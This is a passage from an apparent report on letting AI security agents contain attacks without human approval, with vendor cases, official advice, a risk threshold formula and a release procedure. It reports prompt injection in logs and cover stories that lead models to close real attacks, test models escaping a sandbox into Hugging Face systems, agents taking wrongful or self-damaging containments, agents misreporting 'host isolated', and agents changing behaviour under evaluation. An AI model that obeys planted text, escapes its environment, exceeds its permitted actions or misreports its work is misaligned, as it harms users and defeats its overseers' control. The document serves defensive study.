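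Specialised agents then add their findings to the case. For an AWS alert, one agent examines Amazon's activity logs and another follows the same user or address across other cloud services. Elastic forbids these agents from judging whether the activity is malicious, so that their interpretations don't bias the final verdict. A review agent, which can't query for more data, reads the whole case and writes the verdict, a timeline and a numbered list of recommended actions. If it is highly confident that the attack is real, the workflow can raise the case's severity and message the analysts.

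Elastic says the whole investigation takes under three minutes, compared with 30 for an analyst working by hand. An analyst then decides whether to act on the case, close it or escalate it. Elastic doesn't describe how the analyst would remove the role and shut out whoever created it, or how the team would recover afterwards. The agents' verdicts can close alerts and cases automatically, but Elastic doesn't describe them triggering any containment.

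Wrongly closing a case leaves an intruder undisturbed, so accuracy matters here too. Elastic reports that 92% of its AI verdicts are now correct, up from 60%, without a change of model. It achieved this by giving the agents more context, including the investigation guide for each detection rule and analysts' reasons for closing earlier cases. An 8% error rate may be tolerable at Elastic, where analysts confirm most verdicts with a click in Slack, but it would be high for verdicts that automatically isolated computers. Elastic also lets AI close 12% of cases on its own and has measured the accuracy of its verdicts at every confidence level. A team considering automatic containment can do the same for the verdicts that would trigger it.

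### Other teams that describe triage

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built a tool called CLUE for its security team. According to Anthropic (2026), CLUE classifies each alert and scores its confidence before an analyst sees it. It also investigates analysts' questions by searching logs, Slack messages, internal documents and code. In 30 days CLUE made about 27,000 tool calls, which at the reported average of 25 per investigation is roughly 1,100 investigations, or 36 a day.

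The share of alerts that were false positives fell from about a third to 7%. The team finds accuracy harder to measure than speed. It reviews CLUE's classifications and tracks disagreements, but is still working out how often Claude catches something analysts would have missed, and the reverse. Until it knows, it can't estimate how often an action based on CLUE's verdict would be wrong.

Anthropic also scripts its agent less than Box and Elastic do. Box imposes a fixed order of checks, and Elastic writes the method for each kind of investigation into the agent's instructions. Anthropic gives Claude tools and a goal and lets it choose the path, because Claude sometimes finds context that a script would have missed. Claude may therefore investigate the same alert differently on different days, which the team accepts. This variation does little harm while analysts make the decisions. If Claude's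 verdicts triggered isolation, the same activity might take a computer offline one day but not the next.

Carvana, an American online used-car retailer, expanded its agent's role in stages. Torq's *Hyper-AUTO-Mation* describes a 2025 conference session with Dina Mathers, Carvana's chief information security officer. Carvana first let Torq's agent triage lower-risk cases by following a runbook, and an analyst reviewed its conclusions before any remediation or closure. The company later gave the agent more tasks, such as questioning employees over Slack to close a case. Torq doesn't list any containment actions among these tasks or say whether analysts still review every remediation.

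Kevin Murrietta, SOC team lead at Carvana, said in a December 2024 Torq announcement that Torq's products handled 100% of Carvana's Tier-1 alerts, the ones first-line analysts deal with. The figure measures triage, and by the 2025 session it also covered Tier-2 events.

Microsoft's customer stories also describe agents that sort alerts. At St. Luke's University Health Network, the phishing agent saves analysts more than 200 hours a month, according to Microsoft (2026). An unnamed telecommunications company used another Microsoft agent on more than 40,000 alerts about possible data leaks in 90 days, and the agent picked out the most critical 10% for investigation. Microsoft doesn't report how many of the other 36,000 or so were real leaks.

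Service providers that use agents internally describe similar work:

- eSentire, an MDR provider, used Claude to reproduce its top analysts' investigations. Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock* reports that the results matched those analysts 95% of the time across 1,000 investigations, which leaves about 50 that did not.
- Google tries out new agents in Mandiant Threat Defence, its managed service. Jon Ramsey, who runs Google Cloud's security business, told Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud on the road to autonomous SecOps*, that writing code took a quarter of the development time for the triage agent, and making it reliable took the rest.

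Google's own security operations center also uses agents. Claw Times (2026) quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai as saying that the agents triage tens of thousands of threat reports a month and cut "threat mitigation time" by more than 90%. Mitigation can include containment, but the agents could have achieved this reduction by reading reports faster, without acting on live systems.

### Why Exeter Finance and Tyson Foods require approval

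Security engineers Ankit Gupta of the car-loan company Exeter Finance and Shilpi Mittal of the food producer Tyson Foods spoke at the RSAC security conference in March 2026. They had built an AI assistant for security operations and concluded that too much autonomy breaks production systems, according to American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026). Both teams adopted a "no gate, no action" rule, under which the assistant can only read data by default and an analyst must approve any response.

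They gave three reasons. A wrong action can create a new incident on top of the one the team is investigating. Language models also don't reliably separate instructions from data, so an attacker can hide a command in a log, support ticket or image that the assistant reads, and an assistant that can act might carry it out. Finally, the benefits didn't depend on autonomy. Gupta and Mittal reported that the average time to detect a threat fell by 36%, the average time to respond fell by 22%, and false positives dropped by 16 points. Gupta said the gains were in documentation and evidence gathering, "not in the autonomous response".

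The engineers also required the assistant to support every claim with specific evidence, and they kept testing it with simulated attacks, including attempts to make it leak data or misuse its tools. These measures would also be useful for an agent with containment authority, but the two teams added them to human approval rather than replacing it.

American Banker doesn't report which action went wrong, how often, or whether it affected a live system. The talk is good evidence that two security teams chose to withhold authority from agents, but weaker evidence of how often agents cause incidents when they have it. If a team took an hour to respond, a 22% cut from using a read-only assistant would bring that to 47 minutes, still longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes. A team facing fast attacks would need some other way to contain them, such as a fixed playbook.

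An unnamed CISO at a Fortune 500 company also has people make the final decision on every action and closure the agents recommend, according to Sacra's *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*. The CISO describes this as the practice "at this stage", so it may change.

### Customer quotations that are too vague

A month before Mittal's talk, Tyson's CISO, Matt Bunch, endorsed Palo Alto Networks' products in the vendor's *The SOC Is Now Agentic*. He said that Tyson had halved its median time to respond and that the platform's agentic capabilities had moved its teams away from manual triage. But he linked the faster response to consolidating tools on one platform and did not mention any specific action or approval rule, so his endorsement does not show that agents respond to attacks at Tyson. Mittal's account of the approval rule is a better guide to what an agent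 may do there, although she was describing an assistant that the engineers had built.

CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* quotes three customers. Emmett Koen of the snack maker Mondelez says Charlotte AI helps analysts quickly understand what is happening. Sean Hays of American Express praises how easy it is to build an agent and mentions "select use cases" without naming them. Steve Tieland of the software company Pegasystems values the controls for testing, tracing and capping agents. None mentions an agent isolating a computer or suspending an account. CrowdStrike also advertises a 90% cut in incident response time, based on a customer's own assessment, but faster investigation alone could explain that.

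Torq advertises that 95% of Tier-1 cases are "auto-remediated". A buyer needs to know whether that count includes cases in which the software only deleted a phishing email or closed a ticket before treating it as evidence about containment. The buyer also needs to know whether an agent was involved at all, since Munshaw, writing for Sophos, observes that many vendors have "agent-washed" traditional tools.

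### What the main accounts include

A buyer who speaks to a vendor's reference customer can ask for the items marked "missing" below. The most useful are the number of containments and how many of them analysts reversed.

| Team and date | Environment | What the agent does | What people decide | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, for 2026 | Its own SOC | Runs runbooks that may include containment | A person reviews; whether before or after the action is missing | About 38% of events; number missing | Types described; count missing |
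| Blackpoint Cyber, July 2026 | Clients' Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts | Suspends accounts, resets passwords, ends sessions | Cases below the confidence threshold | Missing | Missing |
| Elastic, 2026 | Its own laptops, servers and cloud systems | Investigates; closes likely false positives | Whether and how to contain | Tens of thousands of alerts a month | 8% of verdicts; count missing |
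| Anthropic, May 2026 | Its own SOC | Classifies alerts and investigates | Approval rule for containment missing | Roughly 1,100 investigations in 30 days | Missing |
| Carvana, 2024–2025 | Its own SOC | Triages all Tier-1 and Tier-2 events | At first, every remediation and closure; current rule missing | Number missing | Missing |
| St. Luke's, March 2026 | Phishing alerts at a health network | Sorts alerts | Approval rule missing | Missing | Missing |
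| Exeter Finance and Tyson Foods, March 2026 | Their own SOCs | Summarises alerts, gathers evidence, drafts messages | Every response action | Missing | Missing |

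## Deciding which actions an agent may take without approval

Box, Blackpoint Cyber and Pondurance have not published how often their automated containment hits the wrong person or machine, so an organisation has to measure this on its own systems. It should decide separately for each action whether the agent needs approval, because verdicts accurate enough for suspending an ordinary account may be far too unreliable for isolating a production server. The decision depends on how much harm a delay or a mistake would do, and on what share of the alerts the agent flags are real attacks.

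### The case for speed and the case for approval

CrowdStrike reports that intruders take 29 minutes on average, and 27 seconds at the fastest, to move from the first computer to a second, an interval known as breakout time. After that, isolating the first computer no longer contains the attack. Suppose an alert takes two minutes to appear, an agent needs six to reach a verdict, and an analyst on shift takes 15 to read and approve the request. The first computer is then isolated after 23 minutes, six minutes before the average intruder reaches a second computer, but an analyst who is asleep would not approve the request in time.

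A 27-second breakout is over before anyone can approve a response and before most agents can act. Microsoft's attack disruption took 128 seconds at QNET, and Google's triage agent needs about six minutes. The fastest attacks are therefore a reason to use software that blocks malicious activity on the computer itself. Giving an agent containment authority helps most against attacks that unfold over several minutes to an hour.

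CrowdStrike sells agents and benefits from urgency, but government agencies describe the same trend. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In the United States, CISA has responded to many incidents in which attackers used language-model software to automate parts of an intrusion. CISA believes these tools make the usual protections more urgent but don't change which ones companies need (Geller, 2026, *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*). Patching software promptly and dividing a network into separate zones both slow an intruder down, and neither requires an agent with authority to act.

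Requiring approval also has advantages. An analyst may know something that isn't in any log, such as that the IT department is moving a whole office to new accounts that night. An analyst may also notice that an agent is repeating a mistake, such as asking to isolate a third computer that has just installed the same software update. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* states in its subtitle that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. One reason is that a defender whose agent crashes a server stops colleagues from working, while an attacker would just lose a target.

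These advantages disappear if the approver stops reading the requests. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), advice from the Australian government's cyber security agency, lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI. An analyst who accepts all 60 requests in a night shift without reading them adds delay but no protection. A SOC can check for this by measuring how long approvers take and how often they decline. If they answer within seconds and never decline, someone should review a sample of the approved cases.

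### What official advice allows

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) covers language-model agents in general, including those outside a SOC. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring a person's approval before any high-impact action. They also recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. A product whose agent judges which cases are critical enough to escalate, as Torq's Remediation Agent may do, would not follow that advice.

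The agencies conclude that organisations should plan for agents to behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". "Risk containment" here means limiting the damage agents can do, rather than stopping an intruder. This priority suits an agent that approves invoices, where acting faster mainly saves money. During an attack, acting faster also reduces harm, and the guidance offers no method for weighing that benefit against the harm an agent might cause.

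The Australian Signals Directorate's separate advice on cyber defence is closer to the decision a SOC faces. The agency recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". This probably means that someone can approve a narrow, reversible action once, in advance, and that other actions should wait for a decision on each case. The two recommendations are hard to reconcile if taken literally, because every containment action changes the state of a live system. The agency also suggests using AI to run several response playbooks at machine speed while people oversee high-impact decisions, which supports this interpretation.

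CISA's latest advice supports approving containment actions in advance, but it appears to be about actions taken by people rather than agents. CISA's alert of 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), includes this sentence under the instruction to identify system owners: "Designate authorized users to perform preapproved and tested containment actions during an ..." Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported on 3 December that the agency was urging "advance authorization".

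CISA is therefore asking organisations to decide before an attack who may contain it and which actions those people may take. The alert mentions AI agents only as tools for attackers and does not recommend giving containment authority to a defender's agent. A vendor that cited it as official support for autonomous containment would be reading too much into it.

The May guidance and the November alert do not conflict, because the guidance restricts what an agent may do without approval, while the alert shortens the time people spend waiting for permission. A SOC can follow both by letting its on-call analyst isolate a server at 3 a.m. without phoning the server's owner, while limiting the agent to ending users' sessions. The list of actions that CISA wants organisations to approve and test is also a good starting point for deciding what an agent may do. But an action approved for analysts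 is not necessarily safe for an agent, because that also depends on how often the agent is wrong.

Advice published between those two documents is similar. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by repeating that organisations should start with lower-risk uses and increase autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature. It still encouraged defenders to adopt agents. The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, and formal guidance will replace it. DIGIT reports that the advice distinguishes between people approving actions beforehand, people monitoring an agent and stepping in, and no human review. The choice should depend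 on what would happen if the agent did something unexpected.

The UK also plans to build Cyber Shield, a national defence system based on agents, partly because attackers could "move at machine speed", according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Individual organisations would keep control of the agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

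### How likely an attack must be before an agent acts

A simple formula weighs the harm of waiting against the harm of a mistake. Let B be the loss an organisation avoids by acting at once on a real attack instead of waiting for a person. Let C be the cost of a wrongful action, and p the probability that the alert is a real attack. On average, acting at once saves p × B and costs (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the saving is larger than the cost:

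p × B > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C / (B + C)

The figures below are invented.

| Action | Cost of a wrongful action (C) | Loss avoided by acting at once (B) | Act if the probability of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a user account at night | $500 | $4,500 | 10% |
| Suspend the same account while an analyst is on shift | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| Isolate a production server | $200,000 | $50,000 | 80% |

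B covers only the damage an attack does while a request waits for approval, so the threshold for the same account rises from 10% to 50% when an analyst can answer quickly. A SOC could reasonably let an agent suspend accounts at night and require approval during the day.

A threshold of 10% allows up to nine wrongful suspensions for each correct one. At that ratio the policy breaks even, because nine mistakes cost $4,500 and stopping one attack saves the same amount. If nine to one seems unacceptable, C is probably too low. It may leave out the queue at the help desk, or employees who stop reporting problems because they expect to lose their accounts.

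The formula uses averages, so it suits decisions that a SOC makes many times and mistakes it can recover from. If a hospital loses a ward's patient records, money saved elsewhere does not make up for the loss. The formula also compares only two options, and a milder action may be better than either. For example, an agent could end the clerk's sessions immediately and ask an analyst whether to suspend her account.

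### Why rare attacks make mistakes common

Most alerts are harmless, so even a small error rate on them can produce more wrongful containments than correct ones. An agent's sensitivity is the share of real attacks it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless alerts it leaves alone.

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real attacks, and its agent has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. The agent flags 95 of the attacks and misses five. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless alerts, or 198. The table shows what happens if the agent acts on every flagged alert, using the values of B and C for an account at night and for a server.

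| Specificity | Correct containments | Wrongful containments | Share that are correct | Net result if all targets are accounts | Net result if all targets are servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95 | 198 | 32% | Saves about $330,000 | Loses about $35 million |
| 99.9% | 95 | About 10 | About 90% | Saves about $420,000 | Saves about $2.8 million |

At 98% specificity, about one in three containments is correct. That rate is high enough to justify suspending accounts at night, where at least 10% must be correct, but far too low for isolating servers, where the threshold is 80%. Raising specificity by less than two percentage points makes server isolation worthwhile.

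The result also depends on how common attacks are. If only 10 of the 10,000 alerts were real, the agent with 98% specificity would make nine or ten correct containments and about 200 wrong ones. Fewer than 5% of its containments would be correct, which is too few even for accounts. A SOC therefore needs separate figures for each type of alert, since an agent that does well on malware may do badly on unusual logins.

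An agent's rate of agreement with analysts, such as the 98% that CrowdStrike advertises, cannot replace specificity in this calculation, because missed attacks and false alarms both lower it. If the analysts are always right, the agent with 98% specificity agrees with them on 9,797 of the 10,000 alerts, or just under 98%. An agent that called every alert harmless would agree with them on 99% of the alerts but never stop an attack.

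Analysts also make mistakes, so a SOC that measures specificity has to establish which alerts were really harmless, for example by asking the employee involved or checking what happened over the following days.

### The release procedure

The nine steps below take a SOC from no automatic containment by agents to one automatic action, and then possibly more. They draw on the agencies' advice, but the order and example figures are only suggestions.

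#### 1. List the actions

The list should include every containment action the agent could cause, whether through its own tools, a playbook that runs on its verdict, or a customer's script. Each entry should also name a type of target. "Suspend an account" is too broad, because suspending a trainee's account has very different effects from suspending the payroll administrator's.

#### 2. Rate reversibility and disruption

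The six agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For containment, the SOC needs to know how long it takes to undo an action, who can do it, and who is unable to work in the meantime. A first set of ratings might look like this:

| Action and target | Reversal | Disruption if wrong | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| End an ordinary user's sessions | Nothing to reverse | One new sign-in | First to release |
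| Block an outside address | Minutes | None, or the loss of a supplier's service | Release early, with an expiry time |
| Suspend an ordinary user | Minutes after someone notices | One person cannot work | Release after ending sessions has gone well |
| Isolate a laptop | Minutes, or a visit if it gets stuck | One person is offline | Release later |
| Isolate a production server | Minutes for the server, perhaps hours for services that rely on it | Whole departments stop | Keep approval |

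#### 3. Exclude critical systems and emergency accounts

Some targets should stay off limits to the agent, however accurate it is. These include sign-in servers, machines that host many virtual computers, equipment that keeps people safe, and the emergency accounts that administrators use when normal sign-in fails. The accounts and computers that analysts use to reverse containment should also be off limits, because if the agent contained them by mistake, the SOC might be unable to undo it.

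The SOC should enforce these exclusions in the security tool or the playbook. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not enough, because the model may misinterpret it or an attacker may cause the model to ignore it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deny lists and other limits that an agent cannot override, and the NCSC warns against relying on prompts alone.

Intruders also want access to these targets, so excluding them from automatic containment makes a fast human response more important. CISA advises organizations to name the people who may isolate a critical server and to let them do it without further permission.

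#### 4. Run the agent in shadow

A SOC can run its agent in shadow before letting it act, as Blackpoint Cyber did, and compare its decisions on live cases with analysts' decisions and with what later turns out to be true. For each case, the SOC records the action the agent would have taken, its target, the time and the confidence score. Analysts should reach their own conclusion before they see the agent's, because seeing it first could make them agree more often.

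When the agent and the analysts disagree, someone has to find out who was right. The SOC should also investigate a random sample of cases in which they agreed, including alerts that both considered harmless. Otherwise it will miss the mistakes they share.

Shadow running takes longer than many teams expect. A common statistical rule is that if no errors occur in n cases, the true error rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. To show that specificity is above 99.9%, an agent would therefore have to classify 3,000 harmless alerts correctly in a row, which takes two months at 50 alerts of one type a day. The period should also include days when legitimate activity looks strangest, such as the end of the financial year or a large software update.

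Real attacks are too rare to measure sensitivity well in that time, so a SOC can add simulated ones. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test tools in their own environment with noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity, and considers vendors' claims and demonstrations insufficient. Changing the agent's model or instructions can alter its error rate, so the count should start again after each change.

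Shadow running cannot show whether an action would have worked or how users would have reacted. The six agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. The SOC therefore has to keep measuring after release.

#### 5. Set a threshold for each action

The SOC calculates the threshold C / (B + C) for each action from its own costs. It then groups the shadow cases by the agent's confidence score and checks how many in each group were real attacks. Suppose 40 cases scored 90 or higher and 30 of them were real. A score in that range then corresponds to about a 75% probability of a real attack, which is high enough to suspend an account in the earlier example but too low to isolate a server. With only 40 cases, the SOC should leave a margin above the threshold.

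How accurate the agent has to be depends on the action. If one alert in 100 is real and sensitivity is 95%, isolating servers is worthwhile only when specificity exceeds about 99.76%. For acting on accounts at night, about 91.4% is enough. Cases with no score or a score below the threshold should go to an analyst.

#### 6. Release one action on a small group

A team might begin by letting the agent end sessions for 50 volunteers from several departments. IT staff would be a poor sample, though a convenient one, because their permissions and habits are unusual. The volunteers should know what a containment looks like and whom to call. Allowing only one action makes it easier to trace a problem to its cause.

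A trial on 50 people in a company of 5,000 tests whether the action takes effect, whether the notification arrives, and whether the intruder or test account loses access. The group will produce roughly 1% of the alerts, far too few to measure an error rate. Meanwhile, the agent can keep running in shadow mode for everyone else, adding to the evidence on accuracy.

#### 7. Cap the number of actions per hour

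A cap limits the damage when an agent makes the same mistake repeatedly, and it should be in place before the trial starts. The shadow record helps set the cap. If the agent never proposed more than three suspensions in an hour, the SOC could allow five and send the sixth to an analyst. At $500 each, the worst hour would cost $2,500.

A large attack will also reach the cap, just when the SOC most needs to act quickly. CISA tells defenders to watch for high-volume bursts of activity as a sign of automated intrusions. Reaching the cap should immediately alert the on-call analyst, who needs the authority to raise the cap. The playbook software or security tool should do the counting, so a faulty agent cannot exceed the cap.

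#### 8. Test reversal

Someone should suspend a test account and isolate a spare computer through the same route the agent uses, then ask the night shift, without warning, to reverse both. The estimate of C should include the time this takes. If restoring an account takes four hours instead of one, and this raises C from $500 to $2,000, the threshold for suspending it at night rises from 10% to 31%, and an agent that qualified before the test might no longer qualify.

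The SOC should also test reversal when the user cannot sign in to email or chat, since many employees would use those channels to report the problem. A phone number that works without an account lets them report it.

#### 9. Widen or withdraw

Before the trial, when nobody has a result to defend, the team should write down the conditions for widening the agent's authority and for withdrawing it. The team might extend the action to more people after three months in which wrongful containments stayed below the expected number and every reversal took less than 30 minutes. It might withdraw the authority after a single action against an excluded system, because that would mean a technical limit had failed. When widening the authority, the team should add more people or another action, but not both at once.

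Withdrawing authority means restoring the approval gate and checking that no playbook still acts on the agent's verdicts. The NCSC recommends an emergency shutdown that lets an organisation "pull the plug" on an agent (CIR Magazine, *NCSC*). Switching off an agent may leave its earlier actions in place, so the SOC also needs a list of the accounts and computers still contained, and someone to review each one. NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency have published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

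A company needs to recalculate the thresholds whenever the expected harm from a wrong action or from waiting for approval changes. If it hires a night shift, for example, its agent may no longer qualify to suspend accounts on its own, because an analyst can now approve each request within minutes.

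## How agent-executed containment fails and how to notice it

An employee whose account is wrongly suspended usually phones the help desk, so a SOC hears of that mistake within hours. Other failures produce no complaint, so the SOC has to look for them. If an agent suspends one stolen account while the intruder keeps using a second, the case looks closed. If an isolation command never reaches a laptop, the log may still show that the agent sent it.

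### Containing the wrong user or machine

An agent can correctly identify an attack and still contain something unrelated to it. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured how often this happens in a simulator. In each incident, an attacker played by a language model sent a phishing email, used the stolen credentials, moved to another machine and tried to steal data. The defending model had 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, isolate hosts, block domains or reset users. Four models each went through 40 incidents. The last column in the table below is derived from the two before it.

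| Model | Incidents in which it contained something | Incidents with a wrongful containment | Share of incidents with a wrongful containment, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited longest before acting. It looks the most careful in large part because it contained nothing in 15 of the 40 incidents. When it acted, it hit a wrong target about as often as DeepSeek 3.2 did.

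All four models identified the real threat when they acted, so better detection alone would not have prevented these errors. Depending on the model, only 38% to 54% of containment actions came after the model had fetched trusted evidence about the target. A reviewer can spot a missing check by looking in the agent's trace for an isolation with no earlier query about that machine. Software outside the model can also block any isolation that lacks such a query.

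Stale or missing data causes a different kind of wrongful containment. *SecODD* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that sees a server renaming files in bulk, as ransomware does. The agent isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account it runs under, which interrupts a service that customers use. The renaming was part of an approved data migration, but the agent's rules did not include the migration window.

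Wrongful containments that cluster around planned work, or that begin when a data source stops sending data, suggest this cause. An empty result from a change calendar can mean that no work is planned or that the calendar is unavailable, and an agent that cannot tell the difference should not act on it. *SecODD* proposes reducing the agent's authority when information about changes is missing, requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and suspending the authority after repeated false positives on the same class of critical system.

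### Containment that leaves the attacker inside

An alert usually identifies one account or computer, and an agent that contains only that account or computer may leave the intruder another way in. The closest experimental evidence comes from *SecRespond* (2026), which gave 23 models disk snapshots of ten compromised cloud machines, along with alerts and scan results. The models had to report every intrusion and weakness and plan the clean-up. They reliably found the problems that alerts pointed to but struggled to find intrusions that had triggered no alert. No model fully detected and remediated the problems on any machine.

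The visible sign is activity that continues after containment, such as a sign-in to a second account from the address used to access the first. The SOC should search all accounts for the intruder's addresses, devices and tools before closing the case. Suspending the first account may alert the intruder, so this search should start at the same time as the suspension.

Containment can also fail because the action never takes effect. A laptop that is switched off cannot receive an isolation command. Depending on the security tool, the command may wait until the laptop reconnects or may expire. The agent may write "host isolated" in its case summary when it has only sent the request. Account actions have the same weakness, because an intruder's access token can keep working after the success message.

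To catch this, a separate check should read the target's state from the security tool or identity service a few minutes later, and again when an offline machine reconnects. The case summary should report that state, not the agent's own description. If an analyst later decides that the alert was false, someone has to cancel any command still waiting. Otherwise a laptop that was offline could lose network access when it reconnects, even though the SOC has already closed the case.

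### One error that produces many actions

*BlueSTAR* (2026) recorded an extreme case of a model repeating an error. gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, read raw events from a test network during an attack on the system that issues the network's digital certificates. The researchers logged the model's actions without executing them. In eight minutes the model issued 469 actions, of which 313 would have isolated the defender's own machine. Five more would have deleted the account of a server that issues certificates. Only 18 actions had correct targets.

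A newer model would probably do better, but the SOC could have avoided the worst damage without one by excluding those two machines from the agent's action scope. That would have blocked 318 of the 451 wrong actions, including every action that *BlueSTAR* classes as dangerous. The rest were noise or could not run. The model's input also matters. In a second design, the model worked from signals instead of raw events and took four actions against the same attack, all correct, but four actions are too few to establish an error rate.

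A repeated error shows up as a burst of similar actions or many actions against one target, and an hourly cap stops the burst. Errors can also build on each other, which is harder to see because each action looks different. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-aid company Starkey, warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent may respond to its first mistake with further actions that make things worse. For example, an agent isolates a healthy server, the server stops sending logs, and the agent takes the missing logs as a sign of tampering and isolates the server's neighbour. A SOC can reduce this risk by showing the agent its earlier actions and requiring approval for a second containment in the same case.

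#### Permissions that exceed the task

Excessive permissions make an agent's errors more damaging, though they may not make them more frequent. The model in *BlueSTAR* could delete accounts, which is much harder to reverse than suspending them. Excessive permissions also give more access to an attacker who takes over the agent. The law firm Covington, summarising the May 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners, notes that agents often combine permissions across several tools, so one compromised agent can expose many systems.

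An administrator can find an agent's excess permissions before anything goes wrong by comparing the permissions it holds with those it used in the past three months. The administrator can then remove the unused ones, but someone should check each one first, because permissions for rare emergencies will also show up as unused.

#### Approvals given by habit

An approval gate can fail when analysts approve requests without checking them, and the log may not show this because every entry still records that a person agreed. A SOC can track how fast analysts answer and how often they decline. It can also test them directly by occasionally adding a harmless request that an attentive analyst should decline, such as one to isolate a spare computer during a documented update.

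An approval request should include evidence against the verdict as well as for it, and the software should merge duplicates. An analyst who received 313 separate requests to isolate the same machine might start clicking "Approve" just to clear the screen.

### Text that an attacker writes

The engineers from Exeter Finance and Tyson Foods warned that an assistant might obey commands hidden in the material it reads. A language model may also accept false statements in that material as fact. An attacker could use either weakness to make the agent dismiss a real attack or contain a legitimate user or server.

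Barnes placed manipulative text in the simulated incidents and counted how often a model used content from it in an action. Obvious attempts succeeded in at most 7% of incidents, and the most effective kind succeeded in 15% to 25%, depending on the model. How well a model resisted manipulation had little to do with how restrained it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the fewest wrongful containments, but the most effective kind of manipulation still succeeded against it in 20% of incidents.

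*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) studied missed attacks in a simulated environment modelled on Google's published infrastructure. A language model reviewed alerts and could close those it considered harmless. It removed 90% of the false positives it reviewed, but it also closed 31% to 44% of the attack cases. It closed even more attack cases when attacker-controlled fields contained cover stories, although its instructions were to treat every field as untrusted.

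Limiting the model's authority worked better than warning it. Canale added a fixed policy that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, bypassing the model, Gemini 4. The model could close other alerts only when its confidence was at least 0.9. In three simulations, the policy sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts, and the model closed none of the other 25. In three new simulations, the model closed four attacks. The policy cannot help with attacks that never raise an alert, and the whole system detected only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had excluded from tuning.

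Reviewers should be suspicious when an agent's reason for closing an alert appears only in text the suspected attacker could have written. An email that claims to be part of an authorised test doesn't prove that the test exists, but a matching entry in the security team's calendar might. Before containing a suspected attack, the agent should likewise have at least one supporting fact from a source the attacker could not write to.

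### How far the experiments apply to live systems

None of the four studies let a model contain an attack on an organisation's production systems. Barnes and Canale used simulated incidents, the models in *SecRespond* worked from disk snapshots, and the 469 actions in *BlueSTAR* were only logged. The studies therefore show how models choose targets and what they overlook, but not how often real commands fail or how long users stay locked out.

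Barnes's error rates do not apply directly to commercial products. Every incident in the test contained an attack, whereas most alerts in a real SOC are harmless. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use those tools. Newer models have since replaced the four tested. Canale's study ran in late 2026 and assumed ideal logging, so old models and poor data do not fully explain the attacks missed there.

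Buyers may also see scores from benchmarks that test only investigation. *SIR-Bench* (2026) contains 794 cases based on 129 patterns of real incidents, and *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests 11 models on incident analysis and alert triage. A high score on either would support giving an agent investigative work, but it would not show that the agent picks the right target when it is allowed to isolate one.

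### Why a lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety

Blackpoint Cyber and Pondurance let software contain accounts without approval, but neither company's launch material describes a specific wrongful suspension. The omission is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen. An employee who loses access sees an ordinary lockout and may never learn that an agent caused it. The organisation can restore the account in minutes and has little reason to publicise the error.

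Systems for sharing information about such failures are also at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists incident information sharing among areas for future work. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's preferred term for AI.

Even an organisation that follows the latest US advice might not count a wrongful suspension as an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An agent that suspends the wrong person while acting within its permitted scope probably doesn't meet this definition. Actions caused by text an attacker planted don't meet it either, because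 the agencies treat them as instructed. NSA's press release (2026) is worded more broadly and covers significant actions outside the user's intent. A SOC should record every wrongful containment, whichever definition applies.

### Safeguards that still work when the verdict is wrong

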